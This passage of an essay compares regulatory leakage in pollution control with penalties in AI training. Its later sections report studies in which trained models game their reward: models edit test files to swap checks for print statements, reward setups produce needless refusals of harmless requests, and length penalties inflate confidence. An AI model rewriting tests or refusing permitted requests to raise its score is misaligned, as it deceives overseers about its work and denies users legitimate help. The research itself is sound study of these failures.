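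Michael Greenstone (2003) used this difference to study iron and steel plants between 1987 and 1997. In violating counties, releases of the regulated pollutants fell about as much in water, land and other media as in the air. He found little evidence that plants had shifted pollution from the air to other media. Two other studies, of solvents and of chemical plants, also did not find that the air rules caused such a shift.

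Gibson suspected that averaging had hidden the effect in earlier studies. When he plotted plants' air emissions against their distance from a monitor that had recorded a violation, only plants within about a kilometre had cut their emissions. Regulators seem to have concentrated on the plants closest to the monitor. If one plant in ten cuts its emissions by 38% and the rest do nothing, the county average falls by less than 4%. Two of the earlier studies also measured year-to-year changes, and a plant that cuts its emissions once and then holds them steady for nine years shows no change in most of the data. When Gibson repeated his analysis using the earlier methods, the estimated fall in air emissions shrank to between 1% and 8%.

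His main analysis uses the EPA's Toxic Release Inventory for 1992 to 2014 to compare plants near monitors that recorded violations with other plants, before and after the rules applied. The regulated plants cut their particulate emissions (soot and dust) by 38%, but their releases to water rose by 105%. Changes in releases to other media were not statistically significant. Plants that emitted nothing into the air had no such rise in water pollution, so a general trend in reporting is an unlikely explanation.

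The doubling in water pollution started from a small base, because the average plant put about six times as much into the air as into water. On that ratio, the added water pollution weighs a little under half as much as the air pollution removed. This estimate is crude because the two percentages come from different sets of plants, and most plants report engineering estimates instead of measurements. The rise in water pollution is also not statistically significant at some other cut-off distances.

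Gibson and Greenstone disagree most sharply about metals. For primary metals, which include iron and steel, Gibson estimates that air emissions fell by 4% while water releases rose by 219%. Each industry's estimate is based on few regulated plants, and he treats the differences between industries as only suggestive.

It is unclear whether people benefited overall from the shift from air to water pollution. There are few reliable studies of how water pollution affects health, and the Clean Water Act's priority list had only 126 chemicals, compared with 689 in Gibson's inventory data. The benefits of cleaner air near a city monitor could easily outweigh the harm from dirtier wastewater, but Gibson didn't try to calculate whether they did.

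### Cheap compounds first

Ground-level ozone irritates the lungs and can kill. It forms when volatile organic compounds, a large family of chemicals that evaporate easily, react with nitrogen oxides in the air. Some of these compounds are almost 80 times as reactive as others. Starting in 1989, federal rules limited the total amount that could evaporate from gasoline and let refiners decide how to comply. California's rule, which took effect in 1996, also specifically limited the most reactive compounds.

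Auffhammer and Kellogg (2011), in *Clearing the Air?*, compared ozone just before and just after each gasoline rule began, in places with and without it. The federal rules made no measurable difference. California's rules cut ozone by 16% in the area from Los Angeles to San Diego, which had the state's worst air. Refiners under the federal rules removed the compounds that were cheapest to take out, chiefly butane, which does little to form ozone.

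Suppose a batch of gasoline gives off 10 units of butane, each with an ozone potential of 1, and 2 units of a reactive compound, each with a potential of 20, for a total of 50. A rule requires the refiner to cut the 12 units of vapour by a quarter. The refiner can comply by removing 3 units of butane, which lowers the ozone potential to 47, or by removing both units of the reactive compound and one of butane, which lowers it to 9. If butane is cheaper to remove, the refiner will remove only butane.

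The flexible standards limited vapour, but people cared about ozone, and the harm mostly remained. This isn't strictly displacement, because nobody showed that the reactive compounds increased. The flexible standards were also poor value, despite being cheaper. In *Improving Air Quality by Reformulating Gasoline*, a summary for the magazine *Resources*, Auffhammer and Kellogg estimate that they cost 1 to 1.5 cents a gallon, compared with 8 to 11 cents for California's. By their rough calculation, the deaths prevented by California's rule were enough to justify its cost, though the ozone benefits were limited in other parts of the state.

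In *Localizing Environmental Regulation*, a preliminary follow-up, Aldy and Auffhammer (2023) rebuilt the data and extended them beyond 2003. Federal reformulated gasoline did slightly better than in the original study, reducing ozone by 3 to 5% up to 2003, but it had no effect afterwards. California's fuel reduced ozone by 10 to 15% up to 2003 and by more than 20% afterwards, when the state's tighter car standards may have contributed. They also found that other state fuel rules cut vehicles' emissions of volatile compounds by 23% with no detectable effect on ozone.

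A rule against one chemical can fail when firms switch to a similar one. Manufacturers used bisphenol A to make hard plastics, can linings and the coating on till receipts, until worries that it mimics the hormone oestrogen turned shops and governments against it. Many makers of receipt paper switched to bisphenol S, a close relative that does the same job in the coating and has shown similar hormonal effects in laboratory tests. Chemists call this *regrettable substitution*. The heroin and cocaine in Yudkowsky's story follow the same pattern. A firm that needs a molecule with certain properties will look first among molecules that resemble the forbidden one, and the resemblance that makes them useful may also make them harmful.

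### Other plants in the same firm

A firm with several plants can also respond to a rule by polluting more where the rule doesn't apply. In a 2016 working paper, Gibson studied plants in counties that met the air standard whose firms had a regulated plant elsewhere. He found that each regulated plant raised air emissions at these sister plants by 13%. The table shows his calculation for an average regulated firm.

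| Plants | Number | Air emissions before the rule, pounds per plant | Change per plant | Total change, pounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated | 1.4 | 8,970 | −38% | −4,772 |
| Sister plants in other counties | 21 | 717 | +18% | +2,740 |
| Whole firm | 22.4 | – | – | −2,032 |

The leakage rate is 2,740 divided by 4,772, or 57%. The published article lowers the 13% to 11%, which would make the rate about 49% if nothing else in the table changed. Either way, the increase at each sister plant is small but adds up because there are so many plants. The drain model predicts the same pattern when an optimizer can draw on many exposed attributes.

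Gibson checked the result against firms whose plants were in violating counties but far from the monitors, where regulators had left them alone. Their sister plants did not emit more. He also found no sign that other firms' plants made up for the cuts, although he could test this only indirectly. The inventory covers only large plants, which are more likely to have sister plants, so the rate for industry as a whole may be lower.

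The rule probably still did good. The firm's total emissions fell, and the pollution that moved went to counties with cleaner air and, on average, a third as many people. If each extra pound does more harm where the air is already dirty, the pounds that moved did less damage than they would have in the original counties. A rule can therefore produce a clear gain even with a leakage rate above one half, when the exposed attribute has low sensitivity.

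### Upstream and downstream of a monitor

A water monitoring station detects only pollution from upstream. China built a national network of these stations in the 1990s, mainly for scientific purposes. In 2003 the central government set explicit targets for the readings, and officials' promotions came to depend on meeting them. *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2020) compares polluting firms just upstream of a station with those just downstream.

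The upstream firms discharged 52 to 57% less *chemical oxygen demand* (COD), a measure of how much oxygen the waste uses up as it breaks down in water. They also produced about 24% less from the same inputs, mostly because they had bought treatment equipment that did not add to their output. No productivity gap existed before 2003, and none appeared in industries that don't pollute water. The gap was small and statistically insignificant where the city's party secretary was too old to expect promotion. Upstream firms paid more in discharge fees, although they discharged less.

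This is strong evidence that officials enforced the rules upstream of the stations, but it doesn't establish that pollution moved downstream. He and colleagues tested for that by replacing the downstream firms in the comparison with similar firms far from any station, and found no significant spillover between the two sides. Large factories can't easily move a few kilometres, so in the short run the downstream firms kept polluting. In later data, polluting firms had begun to settle away from the stretches just upstream of the stations.

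There is more evidence of movement over longer distances. Chen, Kahn and colleagues, in *The Consequences of Spatially Differentiated Water Pollution Regulation in China*, found that uneven rules along the Yangtze pushed economic activity upstream. Pollution released there flows past more people on its way to the sea, so the move did extra damage. The rules also focused on COD, which gave local officials little reason to spend money on reducing other, more harmful pollutants.

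Nationally, industrial COD emissions fell by 27.6% between 2000 and 2007, and average water-quality readings improved by more than half a grade on a six-grade scale between 2002 and 2007. So the policy did reduce pollution, and He and colleagues estimate that it cost more than 800 billion yuan in lost industrial output. Part of the improvement in the readings may reflect where firms cut their pollution, since the stations could not detect pollution released just downstream of them.

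### Days when nobody is measuring

Some US air monitors ran only one day in six, on a public schedule. In a hypothetical case, the manager of a plant that normally emits 100 units a day wants the town to meet the air quality standard.

| Plant's response (illustration) | Each unmonitored day | Monitored day | True daily average | Average on monitored days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
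| Emits less on the monitored day | 100 | 80 | 96.7 | 80 |
| Postpones emissions to other days | 104 | 80 | 100 | 80 |

The regulator sees a 20% improvement in both of the last two rows, but people breathe slightly cleaner air in one and no less pollution overall in the other.

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to measure air quality in intermittently monitored places on every day of the monitoring cycle. The air was significantly worse on unmonitored days. He attributes the difference to short-term suppression of pollution on monitored days, especially when a city was at high risk of breaking the standard. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped time the suppression. According to the American Economic Association, the counties with the largest gaps tended to have hazy air and one-day-in-six monitoring,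 and their pollution was closely associated with wood products and mining. The suppression does some good on the days it happens, but a regulator who treats those days as typical will overestimate the benefit and may leave a polluted town without a cleanup plan.

Others may have switched off the pollution monitor. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, studied a monitor in Jersey City that people suspected had been deliberately shut down during a notorious traffic jam in 2013. The monitor took 33% fewer samples on days when the local government had issued a pollution alert. Deliberate shutdowns would change the record without reducing pollution, as when ambulance services "corrected" their response times.

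Even under continuous monitoring, firms can time their pollution to avoid detection. Zhao and Yuan (2026), in *Pollution in the Rain*, examined daily readings from 147 automatic river stations in China between 2014 and 2019. The stations raise an alarm when a pollutant's concentration passes a threshold, so heavy rain makes an alarm less likely by diluting what is in the river. After a day of heavy rain, COD concentrations fell where there was little industry upstream but rose where there was a lot. Zhao and Yuan conclude that factories store untreated waste in tanks on dry days and release it when it rains.

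Rain also washes farm and household waste into rivers, so they ran several analyses to rule out runoff as the explanation. They estimate that firms discharge about 75,000 tons of COD a year when it rains, enough to offset 43% of the reduction in industrial COD that the government had planned for 2016 to 2020. The 43% is relative to a target, so it isn't a leakage rate. Some of the firms' waste might also have reached the rivers under looser rules.

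### Carbon and the economy next door

Soot does most harm near where it lands, but a ton of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it is emitted. If a carbon tax in one country removes 100 tons and leads firms abroad to emit 25 more, a quarter of the climate benefit is lost. Gibson says that county-by-county rules like those for soot would be largely ineffective for carbon. At his leakage rate, though, 43% of the emissions cut would remain.

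The usual worry is that the tax raises the price of domestic steel, so buyers turn to steel from countries without such a tax. Elliott and Fullerton report that in earlier simulations of the world economy, the resulting leakage was 15 to 25% of the emissions cut. These results depend on what the modellers assume about how easily buyers switch.

The European Union's response is a levy on imports, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism. Since January 2026, importers of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity have owed a charge for the carbon emitted in producing these goods, based on the price European producers pay. Importers buy the first certificates to cover the charge in 2027, so it is too early for good evidence of its effect on emissions. The levy reduces the advantage of untaxed imports, but a foreign steelmaker could, for example, send Europe the output of its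 cleanest plant and sell the rest elsewhere, which would lower the charge without lowering emissions.

Fullerton, Karney and Baylis (2011), in *Negative Leakage*, describe how a tax on one industry can lower emissions in another. Suppose an economy has 100 units of labour and capital, split equally between two industries that each emit 50 tons. A tax on the first leads it to replace some carbon with 10 more units of labour and capital, and its emissions fall to 30 tons. This leaves the second industry 40 units, and if its emissions fall in proportion, they drop to 40 tons. The leakage rate, which is the second industry's change in emissions divided by the first's reduction, is −10/20, or −0.5.

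The published version of *Negative Leakage* (2014) calls this the "abatement resource effect" and says that it could offset some or all of the usual leakage. Elliott and Fullerton tested it in a larger model with many countries and goods. Which effect is larger depends on how easily consumers can switch to the untaxed good, compared with how easily taxed firms can switch from carbon to labour or capital. The shared resource here has the opposite effect to staff hours in the claims office. The second industry needs labour and capital to pollute, so taking them away reduces the harm it does.

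Negative leakage, where a carbon tax on one industry lowers emissions in another, also reduces what the second industry makes. *Leakage, Welfare, and Cost-Effectiveness of Carbon Policy* (Baylis, Fullerton and Karney, 2013) shows that in its model, negative leakage always means the tax makes people worse off, leaving aside the benefit to the climate. With positive leakage, a tax in one country alone can make them better off even without counting that benefit. So a regulator can't judge a rule by either the sign or the size of its leakage rate.

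Rules can also reduce unlisted pollution from the regulated plant, which economists call a *co-benefit*. The firms upstream of China's monitors ran for about 200 fewer hours a year than the downstream ones and used less fresh water. They also appear to have emitted less ammonia per unit of output, although the national targets focused mostly on COD. Nearly half the firms did not report ammonia, so this estimate is rough. Greenstone found that steel plants' releases to water and land fell, which may have happened because they made less steel or made it more cleanly, but he had no data on output. A plant emits less of nearly everything when it shortens its working day or burns less coal, but adding a scrubber or an incinerator swaps one kind of waste for another. For example, incinerating toxic gases releases more carbon dioxide.

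### Where shifts were large and what regulators tried

The largest shifts occurred where the same firm controlled both the regulated source and an unregulated alternative, and could switch between them without building much. Examples include sister plants, storage tanks and a second waste pipe. The cheap and reactive compounds in a refinery also fit, although the harm there did not move. Where switching meant relocating a factory, little moved at first and more did later, so a study done soon after a rule takes effect may underestimate leakage.

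It also mattered how closely enforcement followed a single measurement. American regulators put pressure on plants next to a monitor, and Chinese officials put pressure on plants just upstream of one. Higher stakes strengthened this pattern, as they had in the English health service, and gave whoever controlled the monitor a reason to interfere with it.

Regulators have responded partly by broadening the rules. In 1998 the EPA issued a single rule for toxic releases to both air and water from pulp and paper mills. In 2015 it set limits on the waste water from cleaning power plant exhaust and new requirements for storing coal ash. Gibson forecast that the 2015 rules would constrain firms because his results showed that plants had been using these outlets. California's fuel standard has the best record of any such change because researchers have measured the ozone itself twice and found a large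 improvement both times.

Better monitoring has had mixed results. The productivity gap that He and colleagues measured was larger at China's automatic stations than at manual ones, where technicians took the readings and local officials could more easily influence them. Automation therefore seems to have increased the pressure on upstream firms, but it did not protect the water just downstream of the station. Inspections by teams from Beijing sharply reduced discharges in the rain during the month of the visit, but the old pattern returned within another month. Zhao and Yuan recommend continuous monitoring at each factory's pipe, where rain can't hide the waste, but this would miss any waste that a firm sends away by lorry.

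Regulators have begun to restrict families of chemicals instead of single members. The EU limited bisphenol A in receipt paper from January 2020 without limiting bisphenol S. Its rule for food packaging, adopted in December 2024, bans bisphenol A and also covers other bisphenols that the EU classes as hazardous, including bisphenol S. Most products had until July 2026 to comply, so there is no good evidence yet of what manufacturers are using instead.

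The federal gasoline rule also covered a whole family of chemicals, but it had little effect. It limited the family's total weight, so refiners could keep the most harmful members, which a ban on the whole family would prevent. Caps on total emissions that let firms trade permits have a related weakness when harm depends on location. Auffhammer and Kellogg cite a study of one large American trading programme in which firms made most of their cuts where each ton did little damage, rather than in crowded cities.

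Gibson's ideal remedy is a price on every release, in every medium and place, equal to the damage it does. A firm facing these prices would gain nothing by moving waste to another medium or place where it does as much harm. He concedes that such a policy might not be feasible. It would require estimates of the damage from hundreds of chemicals in thousands of places, and there are few reliable studies of the damage from releases to water.

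## Penalties added one at a time to trained AI systems

The developers of an AI system can penalize any habit they can detect in its answers and change the penalty during training, whereas regulators, as Gibson conceded, may be unable to price every harmful release of pollutants. Developers can also train the same system again without the penalty, but nobody can rerun a steel plant's history without the Clean Air Act. Experiments on AI training can therefore test whether a penalty caused a bad habit that appeared after it, though few do.

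### How a learned reward leaves things out

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it to give answers that people want. In mathematics or programming, software can often check the answer. For advice or fiction, which software can't check, developers collect pairs of answers, ask people which is better, and fit a *reward model* that scores each answer. In the usual version, a one-point lead means people are expected to prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and a two-point lead means 88%. The language model then writes several answers to each prompt, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

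The reward model is a proxy objective. It learns to reward whatever features correlated with people's choices, whether or not those features caused them. If people tended to choose thorough answers, and thorough answers were long, the score may rise with length even when the extra words add nothing. Qualities the raters couldn't easily judge, such as the accuracy of an obscure fact, may hardly affect the score. Researchers use the term *reward hacking* for training that raises the score without improving the answers, or while making them worse.

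A penalty subtracts points from answers that show an unwanted habit, so it is a weight rather than a floor.

### When a penalty should move the pressure

One shared resource in this setting is the length of the answer, since a short answer has less room for caveats. Another is how far training may move the language model from its starting point. Most methods subtract a cost for moving. At the optimum of a common version, the probability of each answer is proportional to

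original probability × e^(score/β),

where a larger β makes movement more costly.

Suppose length and expressed confidence are normally distributed across the original model's answers. The reward model gives 2 points for each extra standard deviation of length and 1 point for each extra standard deviation of confidence. Developers add a penalty that exactly cancels the points for length. The table shows how far the average answer moves, in standard deviations. β is 1 unless the total movement is fixed.

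| Illustration | Length, no penalty | Confidence, no penalty | Length, with penalty | Confidence, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and confidence unrelated | +2 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Longer answers less confident (correlation −0.5) | +1.5 | 0 | −0.5 | +1 |
| Unrelated, total movement fixed | +2 | +1 | 0 | +2.24 |

In the first row, nothing is displaced, as in the drain model when q is zero. In the second, confidence rises as answers get shorter because shorter answers were already more confident. If longer answers had been more confident, the penalty would have lowered both length and confidence. The third row resembles a quota, because training still moves the model just as far and raising confidence is the only remaining way to raise its score.

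To tell which row a real system is in, researchers need to compare the run that has the penalty with a second run that has the same starting model, reward model and number of steps, but no penalty. Training is random enough that each version needs several repeats. They must then measure the unpenalised attributes in answers from both versions.

### Response length

Excessive length was the first problem in trained models that researchers tried repeatedly to correct. From 2023 they proposed ways to separate length from quality in reward models, and by 2024 they had documented long-winded answers under more than one training method. In most of this work, they tested whether the correction removed the excess length.

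Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, asked what else changes when a length penalty is added. They trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, against a published reward model for 600 steps, with a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They ran each version four times.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
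| Average answer length, tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Share right on open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or factual accuracy, so the penalty caused the decline. This is the clearest case of displacement in the training experiments, although it comes from one small model and one reward model.

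The mechanism is less certain. Lamparth and colleagues describe optimization pressure moving from length to confidence, and note that a length penalty discourages hedging, which reward models tend to score as low confidence. But cutting words might remove hedges and useful reasoning even if the reward model gave no points for confidence. Another run with the length penalty but no reward model would distinguish these explanations.

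The links between habits also don't predict every shift. In 14,375 answers by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault, those that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others. In the training experiment, a length penalty had no significant effect on how often the model gave in to users, although this link suggested it might increase flattery.

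Researchers usually test a correction on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed this way can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the problem or overshoots, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. They construct four starting models for which every such score is identical, although training produces a different outcome for each. This is possible because the fixed answers don't include the ones the trained model will write. Comparing answers from models trained with and without the correction distinguishes the outcomes, but only for the attributes on the tester's list and only if the tester can measure quality.

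None of the 30 papers reviewed on such corrections reported everything this comparison needs. For five, quality fell in at least one setting, though in two of these cases the drop appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues re-tested the method. Twelve showed that quality rose in the trained model's own answers but did not report the other attributes. The rest did not measure quality in those answers.

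One of the re-tested methods had cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 on a standard set of prompts. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the five reward models now gave higher scores to shorter answers, and in three of them the link to length was stronger than before the correction. On mathematics problems, all five gave higher scores to longer answers.

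### Twenty penalties in 200 steps

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, automated the cycle of finding a habit and penalising it. Their method, Dynalize, keeps a list of penalties. Every five training steps, a second language model reads 32 recent answers, each marked as scoring above or below the average for its prompt. It looks for flaws in the high-scoring answers and can add one penalty. A smaller model checks every later answer against the list, and each match lowers the answer's score by half a point. Dynalize removes a penalty when no sampled answer triggers it.

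Researchers used Dynalize to train one model to write a counsellor's next reply to a patient and another to write short stories. Dynalize found 20 habits in the replies and 15 in the stories.

| Training steps | Habits penalised in counselling | Habits penalised in stories |
|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | Telling patients what they have realised, convoluted questions, unrequested explanations, long restatements, several questions at once, filler openings | Pseudo-profound dialogue, garbled text, excessive length, cosmic stakes, sentimental epilogues |
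| 51–100 | Explaining why an exercise works, remarks about the conversation itself, jumping to future plans, disclaimers, either/or menus | Philosophical lectures, whole societies as metaphors, lines repeated from the prompt, sceptics who convert at once, founding a global movement |
| 101–150 | Mini-lectures, hedged questions, elaborate mirroring | Characters whose names change, twists that reveal hidden heroism |
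| 151–200 | Asides between dashes, more explanation of techniques, reassurance about effort and low stakes, over-detailed instructions | Fake documents, chains of revelations |

Five of the 20 counselling penalties, added between steps 25 and 177, are against some form of explaining too much. This pattern looks like Yudkowsky's nearest unblocked strategy, but the table lists the habits in the order the second model found them, which may not be the order in which they arose. That model sees only 32 of the 512 answers at each step and can add only one penalty at a time, so a habit present from the start might not be penalized until step 150. It may also have described one habit five times, although another check was supposed to remove duplicates.

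The control run is evidence against displacement. Baldo and colleagues trained the same model without penalties and tested it for all the listed habits. More than 90% of its counselling replies showed at least one, and the average reply showed more than four, compared with fewer than two under Dynalize. The reward model therefore rewarded these habits even without penalties. In the unpenalised run, the share of replies opening with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. Under Dynalize it rose in the same way until the sixth penalty, which mentions such openings, was added. The first five penalties seem to have made no difference to this habit, as in the first row of the confidence table.

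The comparison can still miss displacement because it counts only habits that Dynalize found and penalised. It would leave out a habit that grew because of the penalties if the second model never detected it. Overall quality gives a partial check on this.

| Average quality score | No penalties, best point | No penalties, near the end | Dynalize, best point | Dynalize, near the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
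| Counselling (1 to 6) | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Stories (0 to 100) | 58.9 | 56.0 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

Without penalties, the reward model's scores were higher but quality was lower. Dynalize led on all five parts of the counselling benchmark. Its lead was 1.14 points on natural, unformulaic communication, which most of the penalties target, and only 0.19 on clinical accuracy. The language model that proposed the penalties also judged quality, but two other judges agreed that Dynalize was ahead. If the penalties pushed the model into unlisted habits, the harm was too small to cancel the gain on anything the benchmarks measure.

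### Retraining the reward model

Baldo and colleagues then tried to remove the cause. They took high-scoring answers from training that showed none of the listed habits and paired each with an answer to the same prompt that showed at least one. They added about 15,000 of these pairs to the original 30,000 and trained a new reward model. It predicted people's choices about as accurately as the original model (78.61% versus 78.48%).

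Reward hacking happened again, as quality rose and then fell while the new reward model's score kept rising. Dynalize found 15 habits, most of them not on the original list. One was ending a conversation with a curt "Night." or "Talk soon." The original list did not penalize brevity, and many of its penalties were for saying too much, so the added examples may have taught the reward model to overvalue short replies.

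This is better evidence of displacement than the order of the penalties, because the original reward model provides a comparison. It is still incomplete because some habits, such as asking several questions at once, appear on both lists, and nobody tested the first model's answers for the second list's habits. Curt replies might have been present all along but too rare for Dynalize to detect.

### Rewriting the tests

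A model can also change strategy when no penalty is added. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models on medium and hard programming problems. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and 3 more if it passed every test. The models could also edit the file containing the tests, though nobody told them to.

In the first ten or so steps, the models rewrote the tests in many of their answers, but the new tests still checked for particular results, which the models' programs failed to produce. For the next 15 steps, the models mostly tried to solve the problems and seldom succeeded. After about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, now replacing the checks with print statements that could not fail. Both models followed this pattern in all five repeats.

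Wu and Tang thought the return to cheating depended on how much reward the models could get honestly. When they used easier problems, the more capable model kept solving them and never returned to cheating, but the weaker one did. They also limited how many correct programs, out of 256 answers, could influence each training step. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to cheating. The omitted attribute, whether the program works, therefore suffers most when the reward is hardest to get honestly.

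As a remedy, they wrote pairs of sentences about taking or avoiding shortcuts, none of them about programming, and found the direction in which the model's internal activity differed between the sentences in a pair. An answer loses reward if it lies further along that direction than the average for its prompt, but gains none if it falls below the average.

The penalty applies only above the average because a two-sided version would give the model a reason to suppress the signal whether or not it solved anything. Suppose the penalty is 2 points for each standard deviation above the average, as in one version of the method, and the model also gained 2 points for each standard deviation below. A program that didn't compile could then score 4 points by being two standard deviations below average, while a correct program with average activity would score 3.5. Measuring shortcuts would have become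 a second proxy objective, much as a weight on checking can draw hours from everything else in the claims office.

The best version of the penalty, which reduces the reward by a proportion instead of a fixed amount, cut the share of answers that rewrote the tests from 99.9% to 24.9% in one model and from 78.9% to 15.1% in the other. The share of new problems that the first model solved honestly rose from 1.2% to 12%. Protecting one attribute helped another because a model does not learn to program during the training steps it spends learning to cheat.

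### Refusing harmless requests

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (July 2026), Yao, Wang and colleagues trained models to answer questions about images and refuse dangerous ones. Their simplest reward treated mistakes on these two tasks unequally.

| Type of request | Points for refusing | Points for answering |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | +3 | −3 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 |
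| Ambiguous | +2 | +0.5 |

A model that can't tell whether a request is dangerous or harmless gets the most reward by refusing whenever the chance of danger exceeds one in three. For ambiguous requests, refusing always gets more reward. The objective includes helpfulness but gives it too little weight to protect it near the boundary between dangerous and harmless requests. A larger model acting as judge classed 42.6% of the smallest model's answers as reward hacking, which included needless refusals. The figure was 48.1% when the test included ambiguous requests.

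The researchers then changed the points for refusing an ambiguous request from +2 to −0.2 and added points for words that matched a reference answer. The rate in the test without ambiguous requests fell to 25.5%. Their next reward also gave points for mentioning objects in the image and penalised words that matched neither the image nor the reference answer. The rate rose at all four model sizes, by 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points. They attribute the rise to answers that earned points by naming objects without using what the image showed.

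Since the earlier reward serves as a control, this is evidence that the added terms did harm. But the effect is small, because 2.2 points on 320 test questions is about seven answers. When a large vision model checked the evidence instead of word matching, the rate fell from 10% to 8.5%, but the questions were about charts, so the task changed along with the checker.

### Looking outside the target

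Studies that fix one fault seldom measure many others. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation* (2025) tested methods for reducing one social bias and also scored the models on others. Targeting racial bias lowered the models' overall score by an average of 1.7 points on race and 3.2 on professions. Targeting bias about professions lowered the score on professions by 3.16 points. Because scores also fell on the targeted bias, the methods may have damaged the models generally instead of moving bias from one group to another.

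In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to find training methods that reduce ten faults, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. In the main experiments, each run targeted one fault. The score was the geometric mean of the improvements on three to five tests of that fault, so a method that brought no improvement on one of them scored zero. The methods also had to avoid significant losses on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions.

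These checks protect a short list of abilities. A method that reduced flattery and increased deception could pass them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that fixing one fault can worsen another and that their methods may harm abilities they didn't measure. In a later experiment on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, they had the agent work on all ten faults at once and rejected any method that made one of them significantly worse. They also rejected methods that increased refusals of harmless requests or the model's awareness of being tested. The checks then covered twelve behaviors plus the general abilities, but they still didn't measure faults outside that list.

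### Broader penalties and better rewards

Some researchers think that crude reward models and narrow penalties cause the problem, and that better ones would end the cycle. *BiasReducer* (2026) makes part of this case, arguing that current ways of editing a reward model apply a fixed correction to a bias someone has named in advance, while the alternatives require new data and retraining.

Wu and Tang's results support broad penalties. They used another language model to flag answers that seemed to exploit the tests, without describing any particular exploit to it. Penalising the flagged answers cut test rewriting from 99.9% to 31.6% in one model and from 78.9% to 23.6% in the other, nearly as much as their own method did. But rewriting a test is easy to recognise, whereas opening a reply with "Okay" is a fault only when most replies do it, so a judge that reads one reply at a time has no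 basis for flagging it.

In the study of image questions, the reward that used reference answers also reduced hacking at every model size, and with the largest model the hacking rate fell to 11.9%. The largest model's answers were better on average than before this stage of training, but 26.4% of them were worse. A better reward model can thus greatly reduce the problem without removing it, and Baldo and colleagues' retraining experiment suggests that one round of correction may not even reduce it that much.

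Wu and Tang's first programming model solved 15.2% of new problems when trained without permission to edit the tests, compared with 12% under their best penalty. They note that restricting permissions is generally easier than monitoring a model's internal activity. Restricting permissions works in programming because the exploit and legitimate solutions need different permissions. A counselling model uses the same ability to write sentences for its best replies and its worst habits, so its developers have no comparable permission to remove.

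## When a finite list of protected attributes is enough

The developers of the counselling model kept adding habits to their list, as Soviet planners and British health officials kept adding indicators to theirs. What the optimizer can do and how the attributes depend on one another determine whether a short list is enough or nobody could ever finish one.

### The strict case

Suppose every attribute uses some of the shared resource and the optimizer can lower each one separately. By Theorem 1, an optimizer that raises its proxy objective as far as it can then takes every unprotected attribute to its lowest possible level. The list of protected attributes is therefore enough if people could live with all the others at their lowest possible levels at the same time, and we can judge this without predicting which attribute the optimizer will cut next.

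In the claims office, those levels are no checking, 3 hours of conversation and 5 hours of rest. If head office can accept short conversations and short breaks but not unchecked decisions, a minimum for checking is enough. If it can accept short conversations or short breaks but not both, it also needs a minimum for one of them. An attribute whose lowest level people can tolerate may stay off the list however hard the manager pushes.

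The lowest possible level can change. Conversation can't fall below 3 hours because staff have to ask claimants questions. An online form that asked those questions would reduce the minimum to zero, and head office would have to reconsider its list even though nobody's values had changed.

### Attributes the optimizer has no reason to cut

The list can be shorter if the optimizer reaches its goal before resources run short. If a better form lets staff close five claims an hour, a target of 250 claims takes the ordinary 50 hours, and the manager can meet it without any floors. A target of 280 takes 56 hours, so the manager needs 6 more. Targets that rise every year, as Soviet ones did, eventually use up the slack. The optimizer must also stop once it reaches its goal. The agent in Yudkowsky's cauldron story needed only four buckets of water, but it kept acting to make sure it had enough.

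An attribute can also stay off the list if it uses none of the shared resource. Suppose the office's letters follow a template in plain language. A template full of legal jargon would save no staff time, so the manager gains nothing by switching. The proof of Theorem 1 doesn't apply here, because lowering the attribute frees no staff time for closing claims.

Most attributes take at least some time or effort to maintain, though. Confidentiality, for example, requires staff to spend time locking files away, which can be easy to overlook. A manager with no reason to lower an attribute also has no reason to maintain it. If the office buys faster software with jargon-filled templates, plain language disappears as a side effect.

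### Attributes that depend on the listed ones

An unlisted attribute may be safe because the optimizer can't lower it without lowering something on the list. When effects are proportional to effort, we can check this with simple algebra. Suppose staff can interview claimants or write them full letters, and people care about accuracy, courtesy and how well claimants understand the decision.

| Effect of one hour (illustration) | Accuracy | Courtesy | Understanding |
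|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Full letters | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Head office requires at least 8 points of accuracy and 7 of courtesy, and sets no rule about understanding. If staff spend a₁ hours on interviews and a₂ on letters, the floors are

a₁ + 2a₂ ≥ 8 and 2a₁ + a₂ ≥ 7.

Adding them gives 3a₁ + 3a₂ ≥ 15, or a₁ + a₂ ≥ 5. The left side is the score for understanding, so that score can't fall below 5, even though head office never measures it. The office reaches exactly 5 with 2 hours of interviews and 3 of letters.

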